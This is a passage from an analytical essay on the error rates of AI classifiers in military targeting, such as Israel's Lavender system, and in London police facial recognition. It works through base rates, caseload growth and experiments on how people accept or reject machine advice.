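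If this account is right, the army followed some of the steps. It checked a random sample of data from the place of use before giving its approval, but the result is still easy to misread.

The reported 10% is the share of people Lavender marked who were marked wrongly, about 3,700 of 37,000. It can't be the false positive rate over the whole population, because that would mean about 230,000 people wrongly marked, six times as many as Lavender marked altogether. Marking 3,700 of nearly 2.3 million harmless residents gives a false positive rate of about 0.16%, or one person in 600. Both percentages describe the same mistakes, so a defender of Lavender could quote the lower one and a critic the higher one.

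The lower figure also makes the classifier look better than it is, because most of the residents were women and children, who were easy to rule out. If a quarter of the residents were adult men, which is a rough guess, and all the wrong flags fell on them, the false positive rate among harmless men would be about 0.7%, which is still low but four times the lower figure. A large and mostly irrelevant population in the denominator can make almost any classifier look precise.

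The size of the sample leaves some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 mistakes, the true share of wrong flags probably lay between 7% and 14%, or between about 2,600 and 5,100 of the 37,000. This uncertainty is probably the smallest problem with the figure.

A larger problem is that the threshold changed. A senior officer told +972 that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence workers and police. The 10% came from an early sample, and the people added by a lower threshold were probably wrongly listed more often. To use invented numbers, if 10% of the first 20,000 names and 30% of the next 17,000 were wrong, 7,100 people, or 19% of the list, would be wrongly listed, even though the original check was perfectly accurate.

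It is also unclear what counted as a mistake. +972 Magazine says the sample measured affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere describes the 10% as people who were not in Hamas's military wing. Since Hamas ran Gaza's government, many people could have been affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such people as correctly flagged.

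A sample of marked people also could not show how many fighters Lavender had failed to mark. The figure of 3,700 is not a death count, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. It also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who were killed alongside correctly identified fighters, within whatever limits the army set on civilian deaths per target.

### The army's denial and the later dispute

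The Guardian also published the officers' accounts. The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the paper that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. If analysts did so, 10% would be the error rate of a preliminary list, and the share of wrongful strikes could have been much lower.

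The denial that the army had any predictive system is hard to accept. According to +972 Magazine, the head of an Israeli intelligence centre for data science and AI lectured in 2023, before the war, on a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions. A later Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, cites three people familiar with the systems who said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants.

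The evidence on how thorough the checks were is more mixed. The investigation in the NZ Herald reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or a related system took from three minutes to five hours, far longer than 20 seconds. But it also reports that at the start of the war the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any. The army told the Post that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

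Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggests that both sides may be describing the same thing. The army describes what it designed the tools for, and the officers describe how people used them in the first weeks. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that Elliott had accepted unnamed sources without questioning them. The objection is fair. A second newspaper found people who confirmed the scoring, but the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. Practice probably also varied between units and from week to week, so both the 20-second and the five-hour figures could be correct.

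The most detailed rejection came later, in *Debunking the Genocide Allegations* (Orbach, Boxman and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that the army used AI at most as a supportive tool. A critic had claimed that Israel misidentified its targets in more than 10% of cases. Orbach and colleagues reply that every army works with imperfect intelligence, and that a strike is lawful if the commander reasonably believes that the target is legitimate and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. This legal argument would be the same whether the true rate were 5% or 15%, so it can't be used to estimate the rate.

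*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. It also finds no sign that the army was using the results of its strikes to correct its models, and notes +972's claim that the army stopped assessing the damage after strikes on junior militants. If so, even the army may have no better figure than its early sample. The 10% is best treated as a reported internal estimate, which shows roughly how many people such a rate would affect but doesn't establish how many mistakes Lavender made.

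### Comparing the classifier with people

Orbach and colleagues also argue that no evidence shows that human officers protect civilians better than AI does. One of +972's own sources went further and said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Either claim could be right, but the reporting on Lavender gives no error rate for analysts who judged the same people. Without one, the software's 10% error rate isn't enough to decide whether the army should have used it.

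A fair comparison must test the classifier and the analysts on the same cases. If the classifier handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to analysts, the analysts will have the worse error rate even if they are better at the job. Both must also use the same definition of a target, and the testers must judge both against the same independent evidence.

The comparison between Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84% also depends on how long the analysts had. A commander with one picture and ten minutes should probably prefer the analyst. But if there are 10,000 pictures to check in one night, the commander needs to know how accurate analysts are at that speed, and their score at a comfortable pace is as misleading as Maven's score in the desert.

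A classifier with a fixed threshold applies the same rule to an image whether targets make up half of the cases or 1%, but people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Evans and colleagues found with radiologists. A test with many targets can therefore give a usable miss rate for the classifier but not for people who will work where targets are rare.

It also helps to compare the classifier with hurried people at the same false positive rate, because then a greater willingness to flag people can't explain a difference in how many targets they catch. At the low threshold in the table above, the classifier flags 990 civilians, as many as the hurried people, and catches 95 targets to their 80, so it tells targets and civilians apart more accurately.

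Armies do sometimes make such comparisons. According to the investigation in the NZ Herald, an Israeli audit found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. Software had handled code words poorly, such as "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, which could mean the fruit or, among Hamas members, a bomb. But the reports to senior commanders didn't record whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm, so nobody could later work out which had been wrong more often.

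### What Waymo's crash figures leave out

Driverless cars provide a much larger comparison between people and machines than any in war. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, compared its cars' crashes with human drivers' over many millions of miles and found that its cars were in far fewer injury crashes per mile.

This comparison has a clear denominator, miles driven, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But it is fair only if the human drivers match the robotaxis in where they drive and on what kinds of road, because a mile on a snowy country road carries different risks from a mile in a sunny city. This is called equal exposure. For a military classifier, it would mean counting errors per person examined, in the same districts and with the same kind of intelligence.

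The comparison leaves out mistakes that injure nobody. If a driverless car entered a road closed for construction and stopped without hitting anything, a count of injury crashes wouldn't include the mistake, even though it would suggest a weakness that could later injure someone.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes far more driving. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about three in 250 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average driver could easily have one death or six over that distance by chance.

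The average for human drivers also includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Beating it shows that replacing the average driver would prevent injuries, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a careful, sober driver. An army also has to choose which people to compare its classifier with. If it would otherwise leave the decision to hurried analysts, their error rate is the right one to beat. But if the money for the classifier could instead pay for more analysts with an hour for each case, the classifier should have to beat those analysts too.

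## From error rates to numbers of errors

In the invented example, the classifier wrongly flags half as many civilians as the hurried people do on the same 10,000 cases. But a unit with software that can sort 10,000 cases overnight will probably use it on more cases than that. The total number of wrongly flagged civilians could then fall or rise, depending on how many more cases the unit sorts.

### The count and the break-even point

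False positives can happen only among harmless cases, so their number is:

false positives = caseload × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The hurried people wrongly flag 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 990 civilians. Suppose the unit now runs the classifier on 100,000 people, nearly everyone in the district, instead of the 10,000 whom analysts had some reason to look at, and only 200 of the 100,000 are targets. The classifier wrongly flags 100,000 × 0.998 × 0.05 = 4,990 civilians and misses 20 targets, so it is right 95% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the hurried people. An officer could truthfully report that the new system is more accurate and has half the false positive rate, even though it wrongly flags about five times as many civilians as the hurried people did.

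Write H₁ and f₁ for the number of harmless cases that people examined and their false positive rate, and H₂ and f₂ for the classifier's. The classifier produces more false positives when H₂ × f₂ is greater than H₁ × f₁, which is the same as:

H₂ ÷ H₁ > f₁ ÷ f₂

The total rises when the number of harmless cases grows by a larger factor than the false positive rate falls. In the example, the rate halved, so the total would have stayed the same if the number of harmless cases had doubled, but the unit increased it tenfold.

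Several things changed at once in that example, so the table below varies them one at a time. It uses the high threshold from the earlier test, at which the classifier flags 1% of civilians, and the low threshold, at which it flags 10%.

| | Cases | Targets among them | Targets caught | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried people | 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 990 |
| Classifier, same cases | 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 495 |
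| Classifier, ten times the cases, same base rate | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 |
| Classifier, ten times the cases, lower base rate | 100,000 | 200 | 180 | 4,990 |
| The same at the low threshold | 100,000 | 200 | 190 | 9,980 |
| The same at the high threshold | 100,000 | 200 | 140 | 998 |

Nearly all of the increase from 495 to 4,990 false alarms comes from the larger caseload. The lower base rate adds only 40, but it raises the number of civilians flagged for every target caught from between five and six in the original 10,000 cases to 50 in the 90,000 added cases. Lowering the threshold then doubles the false alarms and catches ten more targets.

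The last row shows that at the high threshold the unit can examine all 100,000 people, flag about as many civilians as the hurried people did, and catch 140 targets instead of 80. A better classifier therefore doesn't have to increase the number of civilians flagged. The unit can use the improvement to flag fewer civilians, catch more targets, or do some of both.

### False alerts in London

Few organisations publish how many cases a classifier processes, how many it flags and how many of those flags are false alarms. London's Metropolitan Police publishes all three for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and software compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people. If the similarity score passes a threshold, nearby officers get an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

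The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment from 6 January to 16 October 2026. The rows add up to about 295 deployments, 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts. Of those alerts, 17 were confirmed as false, which is about 0.6% of alerts, or one confirmed false alert for every 270,000 or so faces. The threshold was 0.64 throughout.

Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, reports 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives ten false alerts from more than three million faces that year. The rate was about the same in both periods, though ten and 17 false alerts are too few to show a small difference. But the police deployed the cameras more often in 2026, and false alerts rose from a little under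 one a month to nearly two.

The technology used to have a far higher false alert rate. Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against the cameras, reports that a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one genuine one. South West Londoner gives the same share of false alerts, 87.5%, for the whole of 2020, so all of the year's alerts may have come from that one day. Between then and the 2026 record, the number of faces grew about 540-fold and the false alert rate fell about 220-fold. Because the number of faces grew by a larger factor than the rate fell, the total number of false alerts rose from seven to 17, as the break-even rule predicts. At the 2020 rate, the crowds of 2026 would have set off almost 3,800 false alerts.

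So a classifier can become hundreds of times better and still produce more errors, but here the larger number is still tiny, which shows that mass use need not mean mass error. The figures have gaps, though. The force lists about 50 more alerts as true but unconfirmed. If all of them were wrong, the rate would be one false alert in 70,000 faces, which is still low. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. A "true" alert also means only that the face belonged to someone on the watchlist. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 true alerts led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

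A British Transport Police trial at London's railway stations had a very different result. By June 2026 it had scanned over 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that by September the trial had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. There had still been only one false match, and no arrests had come directly from the cameras.

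If anything, the false positive rate at the stations was lower than the Metropolitan Police's. Yet 100% of the alerts in June were wrong. Street cameras would have produced about 200 alerts from the same number of faces, so the most likely explanation is that very few people on the watchlist passed through the stations while the cameras were on. The cameras may also have missed some. Either way, the trial cost a lot of money and scanned the faces of hundreds of thousands of innocent people, but wrongly flagged only one person.

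### Why the use grows

The Metropolitan Police decided to use the cameras more partly because they had been successful. In the announcement that reported the ten false alerts, it said it would deploy them more often each week. It has since begun to mount some cameras on lampposts and buildings and monitor the feeds remotely, which it says frees its vans for use elsewhere. The government is paying for 40 more vans across England and Wales.

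Each check took less work, so the police made more of them. Hardly any of these checks replaced a decision that an officer used to make, because no officer could stand in Oxford Street and compare everyone who passed with the around 18,000 faces on the watchlists. There were therefore almost no earlier errors for the software to reduce.

Use can also grow without good evidence that it helps. British police use retrospective facial recognition to compare a picture of a suspect, such as a security camera image, with custody photographs. The police inspectorate had urged forces to search more, and searches rose from about 250,000 in 2024 to more than 300,000 a year. But Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that when the inspectorate looked again, forces couldn't clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. Less experienced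 investigators were more likely to request a search. Some investigators acted on possible matches without corroborating them.

Pressure from users can lower a threshold, as happened with the same system. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that a laboratory told police chiefs in 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. The chiefs' national council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and within weeks the council reversed the change.

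The complaint had some basis, since some of the lost matches were presumably correct. But an investigator notices at once when a search returns no match, while innocent people who no longer appear in the results never learn this. An organisation that listens mainly to its users will therefore hear more about misses than about false alarms. Israeli officers described similar pressure in the use of Lavender, saying the army lowered the threshold on days when it was short of targets.

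It is reasonable to worry that a better classifier could add to this pressure, though the police cases don't show this happening. If an upgrade halves the false positive rate, a commander can lower the threshold until the rate is back where it was, catch more targets, and tell critics that the system is no worse than before. In the police cases, the threshold for retrospective searches went back down because users wanted more leads. The live cameras did improve, but their threshold stayed the same throughout 2026.

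### Testing the same person again

A caseload can also grow because the classifier examines the same people repeatedly. If p is the false positive rate, a harmless person has a chance of 1 − p of getting through one test without a false alarm. The chance of getting through n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the example's false-alarm rate of 5%, a civilian has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests and a better than even chance in 14. If the unit tested the civilian every week for a year, the chance would be 93%. At the much lower rate of London's street cameras, someone who walked past one every day for ten years would have only about a 1.3% chance of a false alarm.

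A watchlist also multiplies the number of tests, because the software compares each passer-by with every face on the list. A list ten times as long would produce roughly ten times as many false alerts from the same crowd, unless the police raised the threshold. London's lists grew by only about a tenth during 2026, but the British government has considered giving police access to passport and driving-licence photographs. The passport database alone covers more than 45 million people. A threshold that works well for 18,000 faces would produce far too many false alerts with a list of that size.

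Breast screening shows how false alarms accumulate when a fairly good test is repeated. In the United States, roughly one mammogram in ten leads to a recall that finds no cancer. If the tests were independent, 65% of healthy women would have at least one false alarm in ten yearly mammograms (1 − 0.9¹⁰). American studies of women screened yearly for a decade have found somewhat less, between about 50% and 60%. Radiologists do better when they have earlier images to compare, and the false alarms aren't independent, since women with dense breast tissue get more of them. Screening every two years lowers the figure to around 40% because it involves half as many tests.

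When the clinic recalls a woman by mistake, she has more tests and usually learns within weeks that she is healthy. A man whom an army rescores every day may get no such correction, because somebody can act on the first flag.

### One classifier, one set of mistakes

The formula for repeated tests applies only if errors are independent of one another, and a classifier's errors often aren't. If the classifier flags a man because his phone once belonged to a fighter, it will flag him again tomorrow, because the phone's history will be the same.

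Suppose the unit tests its original 9,900 civilians ten times at a 5% false positive rate. It gets 4,950 false alarms whether or not the errors are independent. Independent errors fall on nearly 4,000 different people, but errors that all come from lasting features, such as the phone's history, fall on the same 495 people ten times each. Real classifiers are somewhere in between.

Lasting errors affect fewer people than independent errors do, but rechecking doesn't catch them. If the unit acts only on people whom the classifier has flagged twice, about 25 civilians would still be in danger if the errors were independent, compared with all 495 if they were lasting. In the lasting case, the second flag would also seem to confirm the first.

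A second opinion from another person is more useful because different people make different mistakes. If two analysts each wrongly flag 10% of civilians and err independently, they will both flag only 99 of the 9,900 civilians, but also only 64 of the 100 targets. Analysts who share a briefing are less independent, but an army's analysts don't all read the same briefing. A single classifier has the same weakness in every unit that uses it, so if it mistakes men carrying pipes for men carrying rocket launchers, it will do so in every town in the same week.

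This also makes the classifier easier to correct than a thousand analysts, because engineers who find the fault can fix it everywhere at once. But someone has to notice the fault first, and if the errors fall mainly on one group of people, a reviewer who already suspects that group may well mistake the errors for correct findings.

Errors do tend to cluster in this way. Wilding and Boffey report that, at some settings, the retrospective system produced false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. The evidence on London's live cameras is less clear. Eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether they are right depends on what share of the people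 who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about 5% of the time. If a quarter were, it would happen about once in 2,400 times. The low total is somewhat less reassuring for Black Londoners than for Londoners in general.

### More targets, and less reason to hold back

In war, a larger caseload can increase harm to civilians even if every target is correctly identified. International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how armies may fight, doesn't require an army to carry out every attack it permits. Armies usually leave many lawful targets alone, for moral or practical reasons or because they can't get to them all. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises an argument Shereshevsky made with the legal scholar Yuval Shany that decision-support systems threaten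 this restraint. A process run by people might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might produce 50 a day. An army that used to stop when it ran out of targets could then keep attacking, and destruction could grow enormously even if every strike were lawful.

Fifty targets a day is 18,250 a year, about 180 times as many as before. If 20 of the original 100 targets had been mistakes, the system could be wrong about no more than one target in 900 to keep the yearly number of mistakes at 20, assuming the army struck them all. Lavender was reportedly wrong about one name in ten. That count of mistakes excludes civilians who live next to a correctly identified target.

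The figures of 100 and 50 are illustrative, and Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical. It also depends on the army's attitude. An army that wants to hit as much as it can will strike more when it has more targets, but one that is worried about its reputation or the war's aftermath may use the longer list to choose better targets. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical restraint is already weak there and a shortage of targets may be the main limit left on strikes.

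*Programmed to Obey*, an earlier article by Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Showing that the machine breaks the rules less often answers neither this objection nor the one about restraint. If the rules permit far more violence than armies normally use, a machine could obey them perfectly and still make a war much worse.

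In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write that US Central Command claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour in the war with Iran, and that about 1,700 civilians reportedly died. They ask why so many died if the systems are so precise. They answer that this is partly because the software leads an army to treat more things as targets, without necessarily making targeting more accurate.

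That may be so, but the death toll can't prove it. A toll of 1,700 could come from a careless army that made a few hundred strikes or from a fairly careful one that made many thousands. It is also unclear what an hourly figure of 1,000 counts. It can't be strikes, and it may include the same launcher several times. Dorsey and Moffett don't give the number of strikes or the share that went wrong, and we would need both to tell whether the software made targeting less accurate.

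Better identification also has a limited effect on the total because misidentification is only one cause of civilian harm. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. If a classifier eliminated misidentification and the rate of harm from other causes stayed the same, harmful incidents per strike would fall by half. An army that then carried out twice as many strikes would cause as many harmful incidents as before. Crootof mainly criticizes how the Pentagon makes decisions, but also expects AI to multiply both the number of targets an operator can engage and the number of accidents.

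### The precision paradox

Amos Fox, who writes on military strategy, makes a similar argument about guided weapons, which have been in use much longer than targeting software. In the "precision paradox", a strike hits exactly where the attacker aimed but doesn't achieve what the attacker wanted, so the attacker strikes again and more civilians die. Over a campaign, weapons that armies chose because they seemed safer can produce a long and very destructive war.

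In March and April 2003 the United States tried to kill 13 senior Iraqi leaders with precision strikes. The strikes killed none of the leaders but more than 100 civilian bystanders. Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", was at home when two guided bombs hit the house, but he survived. Another strike targeted a farm where American intelligence had suggested Saddam Hussein might be, but he wasn't there. A perfect classifier might have prevented the attack on the farm, but it wouldn't have prevented the one on the house, because al-Majid was there.

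As with the break-even rule, if each strike has a chance q of working and the attacker repeats it until it works, the attacker needs 1/q strikes on average. A weapon that kills one bystander per strike instead of four kills fewer in total if it needs fewer than four times as many strikes. Failed strikes alone therefore don't explain how precise weapons could kill more bystanders in total, because unguided bombs fail too, and usually more often. For the total to rise, precision must also lead commanders to attack people and places they would otherwise have left alone.

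The strikes of 2003 may be an example, since it is hard to imagine a commander dropping unguided bombs on a residential street in the hope of hitting one man. Guided weapons became more common as trust in them grew, rising from about 8% of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War to 68% in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by Fox's figures. But this increase could just mean that guided bombs replaced unguided ones.

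Fox admits that numbers can't settle the question, because nobody can refight the battle of Mosul with unguided bombs and compare the results. Fox calls the paradox a rule of thumb rather than a law, and accepts that the case for precision weapons is stronger in counterterrorism than in conventional war. The claim that these weapons leave civilians no better off overall goes further than the evidence, but it is much more plausible that fewer deaths per strike is a poor guide to total deaths in a war.

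### Replacing decisions or adding new ones

All of these arguments assume that the classifier makes more decisions than the people it replaces did. If it only takes over their existing decisions, the total number of errors falls, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds on the original 10,000 cases. Concern for civilians then gives no reason to prefer the hurried people. An army might even attack less with a classifier if it would otherwise shell a whole neighbourhood because it couldn't tell which house the fighters were in.

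Even when the caseload does grow, it is a little unfair to compare the people's 990 false alarms with the classifier's 4,990, because the people never looked at the other 90,000 cases. The people caught 80 of the district's 200 targets, so 120 remained free, 100 of whom nobody had examined. The classifier left 20 free. Whatever the 100 extra targets the people left free would have done next is also part of the result, and a count of false alarms omits it.

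Police make this argument about arrests. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 faces between October 2025 and March 2026, with one false alert and 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. Some of the people arrested were wanted for rape or kidnap, and catching them very probably prevented some crime.

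The 10.5% figure doesn't show how much the cameras reduced crime, because the operations also brought extra officers to the area and crime may have been falling anyway. By the government's figures, knife crime has fallen nationally since the 2024 election, including in many places without cameras. Measuring the cameras' effect would require a comparison with similar town centres that had the extra officers but no cameras.

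If the government drew lots to decide which towns got one of the 40 new vans first, it could compare crime, arrests and wrongful stops in those towns with the same figures in towns still waiting. It would have to keep better records, though. According to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, the government has acknowledged that it has no central record of the arrests or convictions that live facial recognition leads to.

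In war, the most useful evidence would be how many people or places an army examined, flagged and attacked before and after it adopted the classifier. If the classifier replaced human decisions, the number of attacks should stay about the same while the number of wrong ones falls. If it added new decisions, attacks should rise, and the extra ones should fall mostly on people whom analysts would never have looked at. But armies tend to adopt new tools when the fighting gets worse, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, a rise in attacks caused by heavier fighting could look like an effect of the classifier.

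A fairer test would compare brigades on similar fronts in a campaign where some got the classifier months before others, or compare days when the system worked with days when it was out of order. If strikes dropped sharply on the days without it and the army never made up the difference later, the classifier was probably adding strikes that people would not otherwise have carried out. This would help answer a question Shereshevsky leaves open, whether an army without such systems would destroy less or would go on hitting as much as its analysts could find.

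To show that the extra strikes prevented harm, the army would also need to count the enemy's later attacks. If rocket fire decreased in districts where brigades had the classifier but not in similar districts where they didn't, that would be real evidence of prevention. The army's own count of fighters killed would not be real evidence, since it may include civilians.

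## Testing people and classifier together

Suppose the invented unit has its hurried people, who wrongly flag 10% of civilians, review the flags of its classifier, which wrongly flags 5%. The unit can't work out from these error rates alone how many civilians will stay on the list after review. If the reviewers judge every flagged person afresh, and their mistakes are independent of the classifier's, they will approve a tenth of the 495 false flags, or about 50. They will approve 72 of the 90 correctly flagged targets, fewer than either the people or the classifier caught alone. If the reviewers approve everything, all 495 civilians will stay on the list. If the evidence that misled the classifier also misleads the reviewers, nearly all 495 could stay on it even if the reviewers work hard.

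The same two error rates could therefore mean 50 wrongly approved civilians or 495. To find out which is closer to the truth, somebody has to test the reviewers while they can see the classifier's output.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In most experiments on this question, a person judges a case, sees advice that the researchers have made wrong some of the time, and may then change their answer. Because the researchers know the first answer, they can tell what the advice changed.

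When a person answers a yes-or-no question and then sees advice that contradicts the answer, exactly one of the two is right. A person who gives up a right answer because of the advice shows automation bias. One who keeps a wrong answer despite the advice shows algorithm aversion, or at least behavior that looks like it. Cases where the advice matches the first answer reveal little about trust. Careful experimenters therefore report separately how many contradicted right answers people gave up and how many contradicted wrong answers they kept.

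Whether advice helps overall depends on both of these and on how good the advice is. Write p for the share of cases a person gets right alone and q for the share of advice that is right. Write h for how often the person accepts right advice that contradicts them, and a for how often they accept wrong advice that contradicts them. If the person and the adviser err independently:

change in the share of right answers = (1 − p) × q × h − p × (1 − q) × a

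Someone who is right 80% of the time and accepts half of all contradicting advice, good or bad, gains 7.5 percentage points of accuracy if the advice is right 95% of the time, but loses 15 if it is right only half the time. Experimenters often make half of the advice wrong because they would otherwise need a great many cases to see enough mistakes. A large loss of accuracy in such an experiment therefore doesn't mean that a good classifier would cause the same loss.

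### Identifying aircraft in seven or ten seconds

In the largest military experiment of this kind, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adult members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features were hidden. In most rounds they then got advice, which was wrong half the time, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" that the researchers described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

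People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. After AI advice, the rate varied somewhat with their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while people who know more are better at judging when to trust it.

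That may be right, but the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was good or bad. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more wrong advice, or that they rejected more advice overall. The paper does offer some separate support, because among participants who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI used the AI's advice more accurately.

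The description of the adviser also mattered. A well-tested human analyst persuaded people most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, people preferred the AI. This seems to differ from the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, whose participants lost faith in a model after seeing it make mistakes. However, participants in the timed rounds of the aircraft task never learned whether the advice was right, so they couldn't lose faith in the AI that way.

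In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. Algorithm aversion rates were almost the same, at 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians.

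The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians'. These higher figures are the better measure of how often people accept a wrong recommendation.

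The aversion figures are harder to interpret. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, so about 258 of the recommendations were correct, and the paper counts 229 of those as rejected. Cadets are unlikely to have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, so the count probably includes cadets who kept their answer because it already matched the advice.

During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If each group's first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, correct advice would have contradicted the cadets about 60 times. They would have accepted it about half the time, and the civilians only about a fifth of the time. These rough estimates could be far off, because people are probably less accurate against the clock than in practice. But despite the nearly equal aversion rates, the cadets may have been better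 than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including training with AI, explains the cadets' advantage, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives this explanation limited support, because background in AI didn't predict whether people followed wrong advice once the model controlled for whether they were cadets or civilians. The groups also differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed them three years apart, 72% of the cadets were men compared with 43% of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries.

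Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment both advisers were wrong equally often, so a manufacturer's unfounded assurance might have had the same effect.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real system

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study closer to real targeting, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of harm to bystanders. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence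 officers than when it came from the system, but the difference disappeared when they got more detailed information.

Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars keep repeating the claim that soldiers will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, and that through repetition the claim risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. These results are a good reason to doubt that soldiers defer to a machine just because it is a machine. Shereshevsky also says that the results come from a single study with clear limitations, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias "in this context".

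But comparing two sources only shows which one people trust more, and they may trust both too much. Soldiers who approved 90% of the wrong recommendations from human officers and 80% of the wrong ones from a machine would look averse to the machine, yet they would still approve most of its mistakes. It also isn't clear that the hesitation was a mistake, since a soldier may have good reason to hesitate over a strike that would kill many bystanders.

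Explanations raise a similar problem. According to the abstract, they encouraged more thoughtful evaluation, but greater willingness to approve is an improvement only if the additional approvals are right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which some explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. An army that adds explanations to its software should therefore check whether reviewers reject more of the wrong recommendations.

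### What people can see for themselves

Two other experiments with simulated decisions to kill gave nearly opposite results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot gave its answer, and they could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. They didn't know that the robot's answers were random.

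When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Reversing the same share of answers at random would have lowered accuracy to about 46%, so people kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. They were more likely to reverse their first answer if they had been less sure of it or if they thought the robot was intelligent.

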